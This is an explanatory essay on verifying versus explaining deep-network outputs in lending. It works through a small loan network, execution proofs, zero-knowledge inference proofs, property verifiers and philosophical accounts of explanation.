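# Explaining individual outputs of deep networks versus verifying their computations

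## What a network computes when it decides a case

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Some lenders now use these networks to help decide who gets credit. An applicant who is turned down because of a network's output can ask the lender to verify that the output was computed correctly, or to explain why it refused her. The lender could fully meet either request without meeting the other.

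Lenders have long had a standard way of answering the second request. In the United States they give the applicant reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample letters, includes a checklist of reasons such as "Length of employment" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Another sample letter is for lenders who use a scoring system in which each item of information earns points. The reasons it gives are the items on which the applicant did badly compared with other people. Choosing reasons from a list makes sense when a loan officer followed a written policy or when each item has its own points, but it is less obvious which reasons to choose when a network produced the score.

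Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the inability to see inside these models is a legal barrier to some uses, such as mortgage assessments. The barrier evidently does not apply to every other kind of credit. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a network that the Brazilian digital bank Nubank runs on all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people, to predict who would default if the bank raised their credit limit. The London-based company Revolut has built a similar network. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) lists credit scoring among its uses, and *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, gives the training data as 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The published results for Revolut's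 network come from offline tests, so Nubank's network is stronger evidence that deep networks already affect real credit decisions.

### Weights, neurons and the forward pass

The basic working part of a network is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each of them by a fixed number called a weight, and adds up the products along with one more fixed number, the bias. An input with a large positive weight pushes the sum up strongly, one with a negative weight pushes it down, and one with a weight near zero hardly matters. The neuron then applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

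ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the inputs, each later layer works on the results of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats the network as a graph of small operations, each of which can run once the operations feeding it have finished. A forward pass is one run through this graph, from one input to one output, and a trace is a record of every number computed during that pass. The trace is fully visible and precise to anyone who has the weights and the input.

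### The loan network

A network small enough to check by hand makes all this concrete. It has two inputs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Input a measures missed payments, with 0 for a clean record and 1 for the worst. Input b measures shortness of employment, with 0 for a long-held job and 1 for one that has only just begun. Two hidden neurons and a score follow:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

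s = h1 − h2

The lender refuses the loan if s is 0.5 or more. All four weights leading into the hidden neurons are 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the two weights leading to the score are 1 and −1.

Take an applicant who has both problems to the full, so that a = 1 and b = 1. Her trace runs as follows:

- The first hidden neuron adds 1 + 1 to get 2. ReLU leaves a positive number as it is, so h1 = 2.
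- The second adds 1 + 1 − 1 to get 1, so h2 = 1.
- The score is s = 2 − 1 = 1.
- Since 1 is more than 0.5, the lender refuses.

The other three corner cases, where each input is either 0 or 1, take a moment each:

| Missed payments (a) | Short employment (b) | h1 | h2 | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
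| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | refuse |

So the lender refuses if either factor is present. Having both is no worse than having one, because h2 stays at zero until a + b exceeds 1 and then cancels any further increase in h1. Every applicant's score is a + b, capped at 1. "Either factor" is a slightly misleading summary for applicants with intermediate values of a and b. Someone with a = 0.3 and b = 0.3 scores 0.6 and is refused, though neither factor would have been enough by itself.

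ReLU makes a difference in the top row of the table, where it turns the second neuron's sum, 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, into zero. Without ReLU, the score would be (a + b) − (a + b − 1), which is 1 whatever the inputs are, and the lender would refuse everybody. More generally, any number of layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer of the same kind.

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), uses the same two hidden neurons to compute "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The only difference is that the weight on h2 in the last step is −2 instead of −1. Changing this one weight out of six would turn a rule that many lenders might defend into one that is hard to defend. The lender would still refuse applicants with a single problem, but the applicant with both would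 score 2 − 2 = 0 and get her loan, even though her h1 and h2 would be the same as before.

Different arithmetic can also produce the same decisions. A lender could drop the hidden neurons, add a to b and compare the total with 0.5. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, but the two traces would share little beyond the inputs.

### Where the weights come from

The loan network's weights were picked by hand so that a reader can follow them, but real networks get theirs from training. The *Introduction* to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares a network's adjustable numbers to knobs. Engineers start with random settings, run some past cases through the network, turn the knobs a little to bring the outputs closer to the known answers, and repeat. They usually choose the direction of each turn by gradient descent. The training program works out how the total error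 would change if each weight alone moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

Nobody writes the rule at any stage of this process. At Nubank the past cases were 203 million records, and the known answer for each was whether the customer had fallen 65 days behind on a payment six months later. The inputs were 291 ordinary features, such as credit bureau scores, and the raw history of the customer's transactions. Before nuFormer, the bank's analysts decided by hand what to extract from that history, such as average spending over some period, and fed the results to a simpler model. Braithwaite and colleagues report that the network learns enough from the raw records to make 90% of the redundant hand-made transaction features unnecessary. They call the older approach "relatively interpretable", and the bank gave it up for a 1.25% relative improvement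 in how well the score ranks customers by risk. They say this is three times the gain that a successful new model usually brings.

People still shape the rule. Someone at the bank chose 65 days as the mark of a bad customer, and someone chose which records to include. They left training to determine how the inputs combine and what each hidden neuron responds to. *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that layers are called "hidden" because the past cases specify what the output layer should produce but not what any earlier layer should do.

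The result is rarely as neat as the loan network. Poole and Mackworth give a good illustration in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of their AI textbook. They take the function "if x then y else z", where each letter stands for true (1) or false (0), and write a network for it by hand. Its first hidden neuron is ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 when x and y are both true and 0 otherwise. Then they train a network of the same shape on the same function. In one run the first hidden neuron came out as

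ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

and the trained network was never more than 1% off. With some effort a reader can work out roughly when this neuron is active, but it no longer stands for anything as simple as "x and y". Other runs can give quite different weights that do the job too. Poole and Mackworth conclude that easily explained weights do not arise in practice, and that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone even to try to interpret them. Interpretability researchers have since tried anyway, but the loan network does flatter the reader, and anything that proves hard to explain about it will hardly get easier with 330 million parameters, the size of the larger network that Braithwaite and colleagues tested.

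A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, also mostly multiplies and adds, but its weights commonly run to billions. The largest of the ready-made language models that Braithwaite and colleagues tried on bank transactions had 4 billion. The input is text, with no labelled entries like "missed payments". Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. One forward pass then gives a score to every token that could come next, rather than a single score to compare with a cut-off. The software picks one token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes, compared with one for the loan decision. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at billions of computations for each word and acknowledges that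 the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

A component of either sort of network is any internal part that researchers might single out, such as a neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (a unit in language models that carries information from one place in the text to another), or a learned direction (a particular pattern of values across many neurons). The loan network has two components worth singling out, h1 and h2.

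### Three questions about one refusal

Small as it is, the loan network leaves the refused applicant with three things to ask.

She can check by hand whether the loan network's output was computed correctly. To check nuFormer's, she would need the weights, her own records exactly as they stood on the day, and powerful hardware, since the bank's daily run over all its customers takes about five hours on 60 data-centre processors. An execution check tests only whether a stated output came from a stated model and input, so the lender with −2 in the last step would also pass.

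One can ask whether the rule behaves acceptably in all cases, of which the applicant's is only one. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or translate a sentence correctly, so full correctness can't be proved. People can instead state particular properties, of the form "for any input x, the network produces an output that …". A reasonable property for lending is that more missed payments should never turn a refusal into an approval. The loan network has this property, because a + b, capped at 1, never falls when a rises. The version with −2 lacks it. An applicant with a new job and a clean payment record scores 1 and is refused, but if she had also missed payments, she would score 0 and get the loan. A property check proves that a property holds for every input in a given set. It concerns inputs and outputs, and it can succeed without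 anyone knowing what the hidden neurons are doing.

The applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 can see her whole trace, which is five numbers long. Her score would still have been 1 if her payment record had been spotless, or if she had missed the payments but held her job for twenty years. The trace would be the same whether the lender ticked "length of employment" on her letter, the box for delinquent obligations, or both, so it doesn't determine which reason the lender should give.

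## Checking that a computation was done correctly and has a stated property

The reason for a refusal may be hard to settle, but other requests have exact answers. The applicant can ask for an execution check, which tests whether the claimed output y equals F(W, x), where W is the weights, x is the input and F is the network's arithmetic. She, or more likely a regulator, can also ask for a property check, which is a proof that the output F(W, x) meets a stated condition P for every input x in a given set X.

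An execution check covers one forward pass that has already happened, while a property check covers every possible pass within X. A lender can run a property check before anyone has applied for a loan. The two checks use different methods, which differ in how large a network they can handle.

### Running the model again

Someone who has the weights and the input can run the forward pass again and compare the outputs. This takes about as much hardware as the original run, and it works only if two correct runs give the same output, which they often don't.

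Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, has too many digits to store. Each addition can introduce a small rounding error, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

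Differences between runs come mainly from batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, so a user's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame the many small processors inside a graphics chip (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results 1,000 times in a row, so the finishing order can't be the main cause.

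The effect on text can be large. The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to always pick the highest-scoring token. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Each token feeds into the next forward pass, so one near-tie can change the rest of the answer. A loan decision is less fragile, because rounding can change it only if the applicant's score is almost exactly 0.5.

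Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the GPU routines so that the batch size no longer affects the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a program for serving language models.

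This fix still assumes that both runs use the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also change a model's answers. An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore may not know whether the provider cheated or just used different hardware. She could accept small differences, but then a provider might pass the check with a cheaper model that behaves almost the same. She also needs the weights, which many companies keep secret.

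### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of the computation in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and one matrix multiplication can compute all of a layer's weighted sums for a batch of inputs. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication with far less computation than the usual way of calculating it.

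Suppose a server claims that A times B equals C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and each inner bracket is one row. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two agree for every r. With r = (1, 1), the sums are:

- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Br) = (11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 50) = (41, 93)

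If the server had written 51 in place of 50, Cr would have come to (41, 94) and the checker would have noticed.

A different r might have missed the error. With r = (1, 0), the second column of C drops out of the sum, so the check accepts 51 as well as 50. If the checker picks each entry of r at random from 0 and 1, a wrong C passes at most half the time. This is because any wrong entry of C is multiplied by one entry of r in the comparison. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one of the two possible values for that entry of r can make the two sides equal. With twenty rounds of fresh random choices, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

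The test saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while one round of the test takes about 50 million.

The checker must keep r secret until the server has sent C. A server that had r = (1, 1) in advance could send C = [[19, 22], [44, 49]], which has two wrong entries but still gives (41, 93) when multiplied by r.

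### From one multiplication to a whole forward pass

With Freivalds' test alone, the server would have to send the results of every layer, which make up most of the trace. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) avoided this in *SafetyNets*, to their knowledge the first method for checking a deep network's execution on an untrusted server. It uses the sum-check protocol, an older procedure that lets a server prove the sum of a formula's values over all combinations of 0s and 1s.

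When x and y are each 0 or 1, the formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy takes the values 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11.

- The server claims 11 and sends the formula with y already added up: h(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 3. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
- The checker picks a random value, say x = 4, and works out h(4) = 23. The server must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
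- The server sends g(4, y) = 7y + 8. The checker confirms that 8 + 15 = 23, picks another random value, say y = 10, and gets 78.
- The checker works out g(4, 10) directly, as 8 + 30 + 40 = 78, and accepts.

A server that claimed 12 would have to send a false h. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false h would almost certainly give a wrong value at the checker's random x, which the server would then have to defend. This repeats until the last step, where the checker does the arithmetic itself. The protocol saves the checker no work with two variables, but with 30 variables there are about a billion combinations and still only 30 rounds.

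Each entry of a matrix product is a sum that fits this pattern. Ghodsi and colleagues start at the output and use the protocol to turn a claim about each layer's results into a claim about the previous layer's results, until they reach the input, which the client already has. They tried this on networks of three and four layers that recognise handwritten digits and speech. The proof added less than 5% to the server's work, and the client did 8 to 80 times less work than it would have done running the network itself.

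Those figures look impressive, but they come from unusual networks in which every step had to consist of additions and multiplications. This restriction, which would have excluded the loan network, meant that the hidden neurons squared their sums instead of applying ReLU.

Later systems handle ReLU. One way uses the fact that y = ReLU(z) exactly when y is at least 0, y is at least z, and y × (y − z) = 0. The last condition is ordinary arithmetic, and a server can prove the other two with a range proof, which shows that a number lies between two limits. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) combines range proofs with sum-check to cover both ReLU and rounding. Its timings come from a network without ReLU, though, because the system used for comparison doesn't support it.

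### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

In SafetyNets, the client knows the weights. If a lender keeps its weights secret, the applicant needs another way to identify the model that should have produced her output. The lender can provide one by publishing a commitment to the weights. To make the commitment, it runs the weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string, so the lender can't swap the weights later without someone noticing.

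A Merkle tree is a commitment that its owner can open one entry at a time. The lender hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string is left, which it publishes. To reveal one entry out of a billion, the lender sends that entry and about 30 hashes, and anyone can check them against the published string. A server can also commit to its intermediate results before the checker makes any random choices, the order Freivalds' test requires.

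A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this output. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server runs its secret model and returns the response with a proof. The server can derive the checker's "random" challenges from a hash of its own messages, so the two don't need to interact and any number of checkers can verify the same proof.

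Making these proofs used to be slow. *NanoZK* (2026) lists times that earlier projects reported for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They range from 67 minutes for the system ZKML to 15.8 seconds for zkLLM, on different hardware. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens. *zkComposer* found that using more than 16 parallel threads did not further reduce the proving time of another system, zkGPT, because the threads spent their time waiting for memory.

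*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much better figures. On a single GPU, the system proves a 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, and a 16,384-token text in 398 seconds. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs about 6.4 cents for the shorter text. It also covers the random choice of tokens, because part of the random seed comes from the client and the server can't keep redrawing to select an answer.

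Solberg avoids the rounding problem by replacing floating point with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The proof therefore covers a whole-number copy of the model, not the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the copy of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, but copies of two other Qwen models score within 1.7 points of the originals on two common benchmarks. The proof is useful to a company's users only if the company serves them the copy.

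Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. He recommends the system for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors who don't mind a proof of well over 100 megabytes. The guarantee also depends on the hash function behaving like a random function.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg, describing a competitor, writes that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. It processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it doesn't distinguish a reply that the server cut short from a complete but shorter one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes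 a design in which the provider commits to the weights when it publishes the model, before it makes any proofs.

It is unclear how close such proofs are to everyday use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. It puts the overhead at "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". Judging by Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents, that estimate already seems out of date for mid-sized models with public weights, but it may still be right for the largest commercial models.

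### Spot checks on a committed trace

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) give up some certainty to make the proof faster. The server commits to its trace with a Merkle tree, and the checker opens only a few entries. The checker recomputes an output from the neurons that feed into it, moves to one of those neurons, recomputes it, and continues back to the input. Recomputing a single neuron chosen at random didn't work well, because when the server had used a different model, the discrepancies mostly showed up in the late layers, and a check on an early layer would pass.

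In the loan network, such a check can miss a false score. Suppose the lender wants to approve a friend with a = 1 and b = 1, whose true score is 1. It claims a score of 0 and reports h2 = 2 so that the last step adds up. The check on the score passes, since 2 − 2 = 0. The checker then picks h1 or h2 at random. If she picks h1, she finds no error and the friend gets the loan. If she picks h2, she finds that ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) is 1, not 2. Each false score of this kind has a 50% chance of passing, and the chance of ten passing in a row is about one in a thousand.

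A cheating server would have far more places to hide a false entry in a real network. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that forging a convincing trace is hard, and all the forgeries they tried on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, failed. Their formal argument covers only a server that swaps in a model with substantially different behaviour, so a slightly compressed version of the right model might go undetected. In return, proving takes milliseconds. They think the method suits providers who answer many queries and face a penalty if caught. That description seems to me to fit a bank better than an anonymous server.

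Another method uses two competing servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If they disagree, the checker can determine which one is right in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the model's size.

### Proving a property for every input

Running the network on examples can't prove a property, because even two inputs between 0 and 1 have far too many combinations to try. A program that checks properties, usually called a verifier, instead runs the network on whole ranges of inputs. The simplest method computes interval bounds, which are lower and upper limits on each neuron's value.

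Suppose a regulator wants to know that the lender approves everyone whose two problems are both slight, with a and b each between 0 and 0.2. On the loan network, the bounds are:

- a + b lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h1.
- a + b − 1 lies between −1 and −0.6, so ReLU makes h2 exactly 0.
- s = h1 − h2 lies between 0 and 0.4.

The cut-off is 0.5, so the lender approves all of these applicants. The three sums cover infinitely many people.

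Intervals can also fail to prove a true property. For example, the lender refuses everyone with a of at least 0.5, whatever b is, because the score is a + b, capped at 1. But the interval for h1 runs from 0.5 to 2 and the one for h2 from 0 to 1, so the interval for s runs from −0.5 to 2, which doesn't prove the property. The method doesn't account for h1 and h2 rising together, so its lower bound for s combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, though no applicant has both.

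Better verifiers use sloping lines as bounds. Here, t = a + b lies between 0.5 and 2. Over this range, h2 = ReLU(t − 1) never rises above the line 2t/3 − 1/3, which goes from 0 at t = 0.5 to 1 at t = 2. The score is t − h2, so it is at least t − (2t/3 − 1/3) = t/3 + 1/3. Since t is at least 0.5, the score is at least 0.5 and the lender refuses them all.

In deeper networks, even sloping bounds become loose as errors build up from layer to layer. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. Either the sum inside a ReLU is negative and the neuron outputs 0, or the neuron passes the sum on unchanged. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases.

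### Why the general problem is hard

Probably no verification method is fast for every network. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), who use verifiers to produce explanations, note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the general problem is NP-hard. Anyone who could solve it quickly in all cases could also quickly solve a very large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

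One of these puzzles is called 3-SAT. It gives a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", where each letter is true (1) or false (0), and asks whether any choice of letters satisfies all the conditions at once. The loan network already computes something like this. When its inputs are 0 or 1, its score is 1 if a or b is true and 0 if neither is. For "x or y or not z", let t = x + y + (1 − z) and use the same two neurons:

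ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

This gives 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. A larger network can do this for every condition and add the results. The total equals the number of conditions only when all of them hold.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would make this fail, because two letters set to 0.5 could together satisfy a condition, much as an applicant with a = 0.3 and b = 0.3 is refused. So the network needs a second output that sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the letters. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

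A verifier can then try to prove that no input brings the total up to the number of conditions while the second output stays at 0. A proof would show that the puzzle has no solution, while any counterexample would be a solution. The network has only one hidden layer, so verification can be difficult even for shallow networks.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) use this construction in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which includes a set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Half of the problems have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones, so they can use the set to find bugs in the verifiers.

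### What verifiers handled in 2026

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many networks that people care about are easier to verify. The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 statements to prove or refute, each within a time limit. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses sloping bounds, adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible, and splits into cases when necessary. It settled 3,164 statements (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

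The test cases differ enormously in size:

| Test set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | the advice meets one of ten rules |
| safeNLP | sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | every point in a small box gets the same class |
| ViT | labels small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | the label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
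| VGGNet16 | labels photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | the label survives changes to some or all pixels |

The 94% should be interpreted with some care. Ladner and colleagues put a test set in the main track if at least half of the participants voted for it. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551 of the statements, so nearly half were easy, but some test-set designers had already removed the easiest cases.

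A separate experiment in the same report shows the limits better, using six image classifiers that their makers had trained to be easy to verify. Given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 statements, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 5% overall and on 14% for the worst network. One of the classifiers labels 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could guarantee a correct label under tiny pixel changes for only 66% of them.

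The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, less than half as many as the larger network that Braithwaite and colleagues tested at Nubank. The ViT networks are transformers, like language models, but their makers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Execution proofs already work on models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They have less to cover, because in a single forward pass every ReLU has either switched its neuron off or left it on, and the prover has a record of which. A property check has to allow for every combination of on and off neurons that could occur within X.

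A verifier's proof may be wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results (or missing counterexamples) for the verifier NeuralSAT and one for alpha-beta-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but it runs in floating point. The proof above, that the lender refuses everyone with a of at least 0.5, leaves no margin for rounding. The guaranteed score is exactly 0.5, so a tiny rounding error on the lender's computer could turn such a refusal into an approval.

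### What can still go wrong when the checks pass

A lender that used the version of the loan network with −2 in the last step could supply a valid proof with every decision, including refusals that would have been approvals if the applicant had missed payments. Ghodsi and colleagues note this limit in a footnote, saying that SafetyNets cannot catch misclassifications "due to the model itself". The check also takes the input as given, so the proof will still pass if the lender has confused the applicant's payment record with somebody else's.

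A property check would expose the −2. Verifiers can already check that raising an input never pushes the output the wrong way, and several of the competition's test sets include properties of this type. But a property check only covers the weights given to the verifier. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on the public. To rule this out, the lender could commit to one set of weights, have the property proved for those weights, and then prove that each decision was computed with them.

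Someone still has to choose the property and write it in symbols. The safeNLP test set is meant for proving that a small classifier treats sentences with the same meaning alike. No formula defines "the same meaning", so the test set uses altered versions of each sentence. Each version is turned into 30 numbers, and the property covers the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier can prove that every point in the box gets the same class, but a user might phrase the sentence in a way that falls outside the box.

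Properties are easier to write down for a loan. A lender could prove that, in the original loan network, missing more payments or having spent less time in a job never helps an applicant. The lender could also prove that it ran the network correctly on the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. That applicant would still not know whether fixing only one of her two problems would get her the loan.

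## Whether a complete record of the arithmetic explains the decision

A lender that can prove it ran its network correctly could also give the applicant the whole trace, with every number between her payment record and her score. That would hide nothing from her, but there is a simple argument that it still wouldn't explain the refusal if the network is large:

1. The trace contains every step between the input and the output.
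2. An explanation of a decision has to let the person who receives it grasp which facts made the difference.
3. The trace of a large network doesn't let anyone grasp this.
4. So the trace of a large network doesn't explain the decision.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 rules out the reply that the lender must have left something out, and it is hard to dispute. A physicist's equations may fail to match the object they describe, but a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the limit on predictions about networks is how intelligible the networks are.

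### Lee's multi-gigabyte file

Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, bases his version of the argument on the work of the economist Herbert Simon. Economists used to assume that people choose whatever benefits them most. Simon objected that people don't know every option or every consequence, and can't carry out the long calculations required. He thought these limits tended to merge. A chess player, for example, can see the whole board and is unsure of the best move only because she can't work through all the possibilities. Simon called decision-making within such limits "bounded rationality", and Lee took up the idea in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (2022).

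Lee (2022), in the Vienna lecture *Limits of Machines, Limits of Humans*, describes an explanation as a sequence of deductions that starts from the input data, follows rules at each step and ends with the conclusion. An algorithm also fits this description, but according to Lee, an explanation is short and uses rules that society has agreed on. Even people who are very good at following such steps can manage only a few dozen, while a network typically needs billions of operations for one decision.

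The condition about agreed rules seems to confuse explaining a decision with justifying it. If a lender refused everyone whose surname began with a vowel, telling an applicant about this rule would explain the refusal well but would not justify it. The argument about the trace depends only on the condition about length.

In his conference keynote *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Lee warned that a badly written transparency rule would be easy to satisfy. A bank could comply by letting each customer download a multi-gigabyte file of all the arithmetic behind her loan decision, but this would satisfy nobody. The European Union's highest court has since rejected step-by-step descriptions as an answer to people who ask about automated decisions. Lee said policymakers are surprised that the arithmetic doesn't explain the decision, because they assume that at least the programmer must know how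 it came about. He told them that he has written such programs himself and has "no clue". He has little hope for stricter rules either, because he expects companies to respond by training machines to produce persuasive explanations.

A multi-gigabyte file is, if anything, an underestimate. Take a language model with 70 billion weights that produces an answer of 500 tokens. It uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the answer takes

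70 billion × 2 × 500 = 7 × 10¹³ operations.

Someone who read one operation a second without stopping would need about 2.2 million years to read the complete record. If each result took up two bytes, the file would be 140 terabytes. Credit networks are smaller, but the same reader would need 21 years for the 330-million-parameter network that Braithwaite and colleagues tested, even if it used each weight only once.

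Lee also makes a bolder claim, that networks may not be algorithms and that today's computers may only be simulating them by brute force. His evidence is reservoir computing, in which engineers replace a network's middle layers with a fixed physical system, such as a bucket of water, and train only the last layer. A network with a bucket in the middle would have no complete trace, but the lender's network has one, so the argument that a trace doesn't explain the decision can't depend on this claim.

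### What counts as an explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim would have rejected premise 2. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), they held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. Here, the laws would describe how the lender's computer multiplies and adds, and the conditions would be the weights and the applicant's record. The trace is the deduction written out in full. Hempel and Oppenheim set no limit on the length of a deduction and didn't require anyone to understand it.

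Philosophers have since found many deductions that explain nothing. Wesley Salmon imagined a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, he takes them, and therefore he doesn't get pregnant. The law is true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

A trace can be full of steps like this. In the loan network, consider­ing the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, and given her missed payments, her short employment adds 1 to h1 and 1 to h2, and the two additions cancel in the final subtraction. These steps take up as much room in the trace as any others, and nothing marks them as irrelevant to the score.

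Another counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the shadow must be 10 metres long, and the pole's height helps explain its length. The same trigonometry gives the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. This is a serious problem for Hempel and Oppenheim's account but not for a trace, which always runs from causes to effects.

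Bas van Fraassen proposed in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a "why" question always involves a comparison, even if the speaker leaves it out. The refused applicant has a = 0.3 and b = 0.3. Two neighbours get loans, the first with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and the second with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not the first neighbour, the answer is that she has spent less time in her job. If she asks about the second, the answer is her missed payments. Both answers are correct, and her trace is the same in both cases.

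Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put almost no restriction on which facts count as relevant, so anything could explain anything if the relevant facts were chosen strangely enough. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a stricter test, under which a fact helps to explain an outcome if someone could change the outcome by intervening on that fact. The pills don't explain why the man isn't pregnant, because he still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them. The flagpole's height helps to explain the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, because sawing the pole in half would halve the shadow, while shortening the shadow with a lamp wouldn't change the pole.

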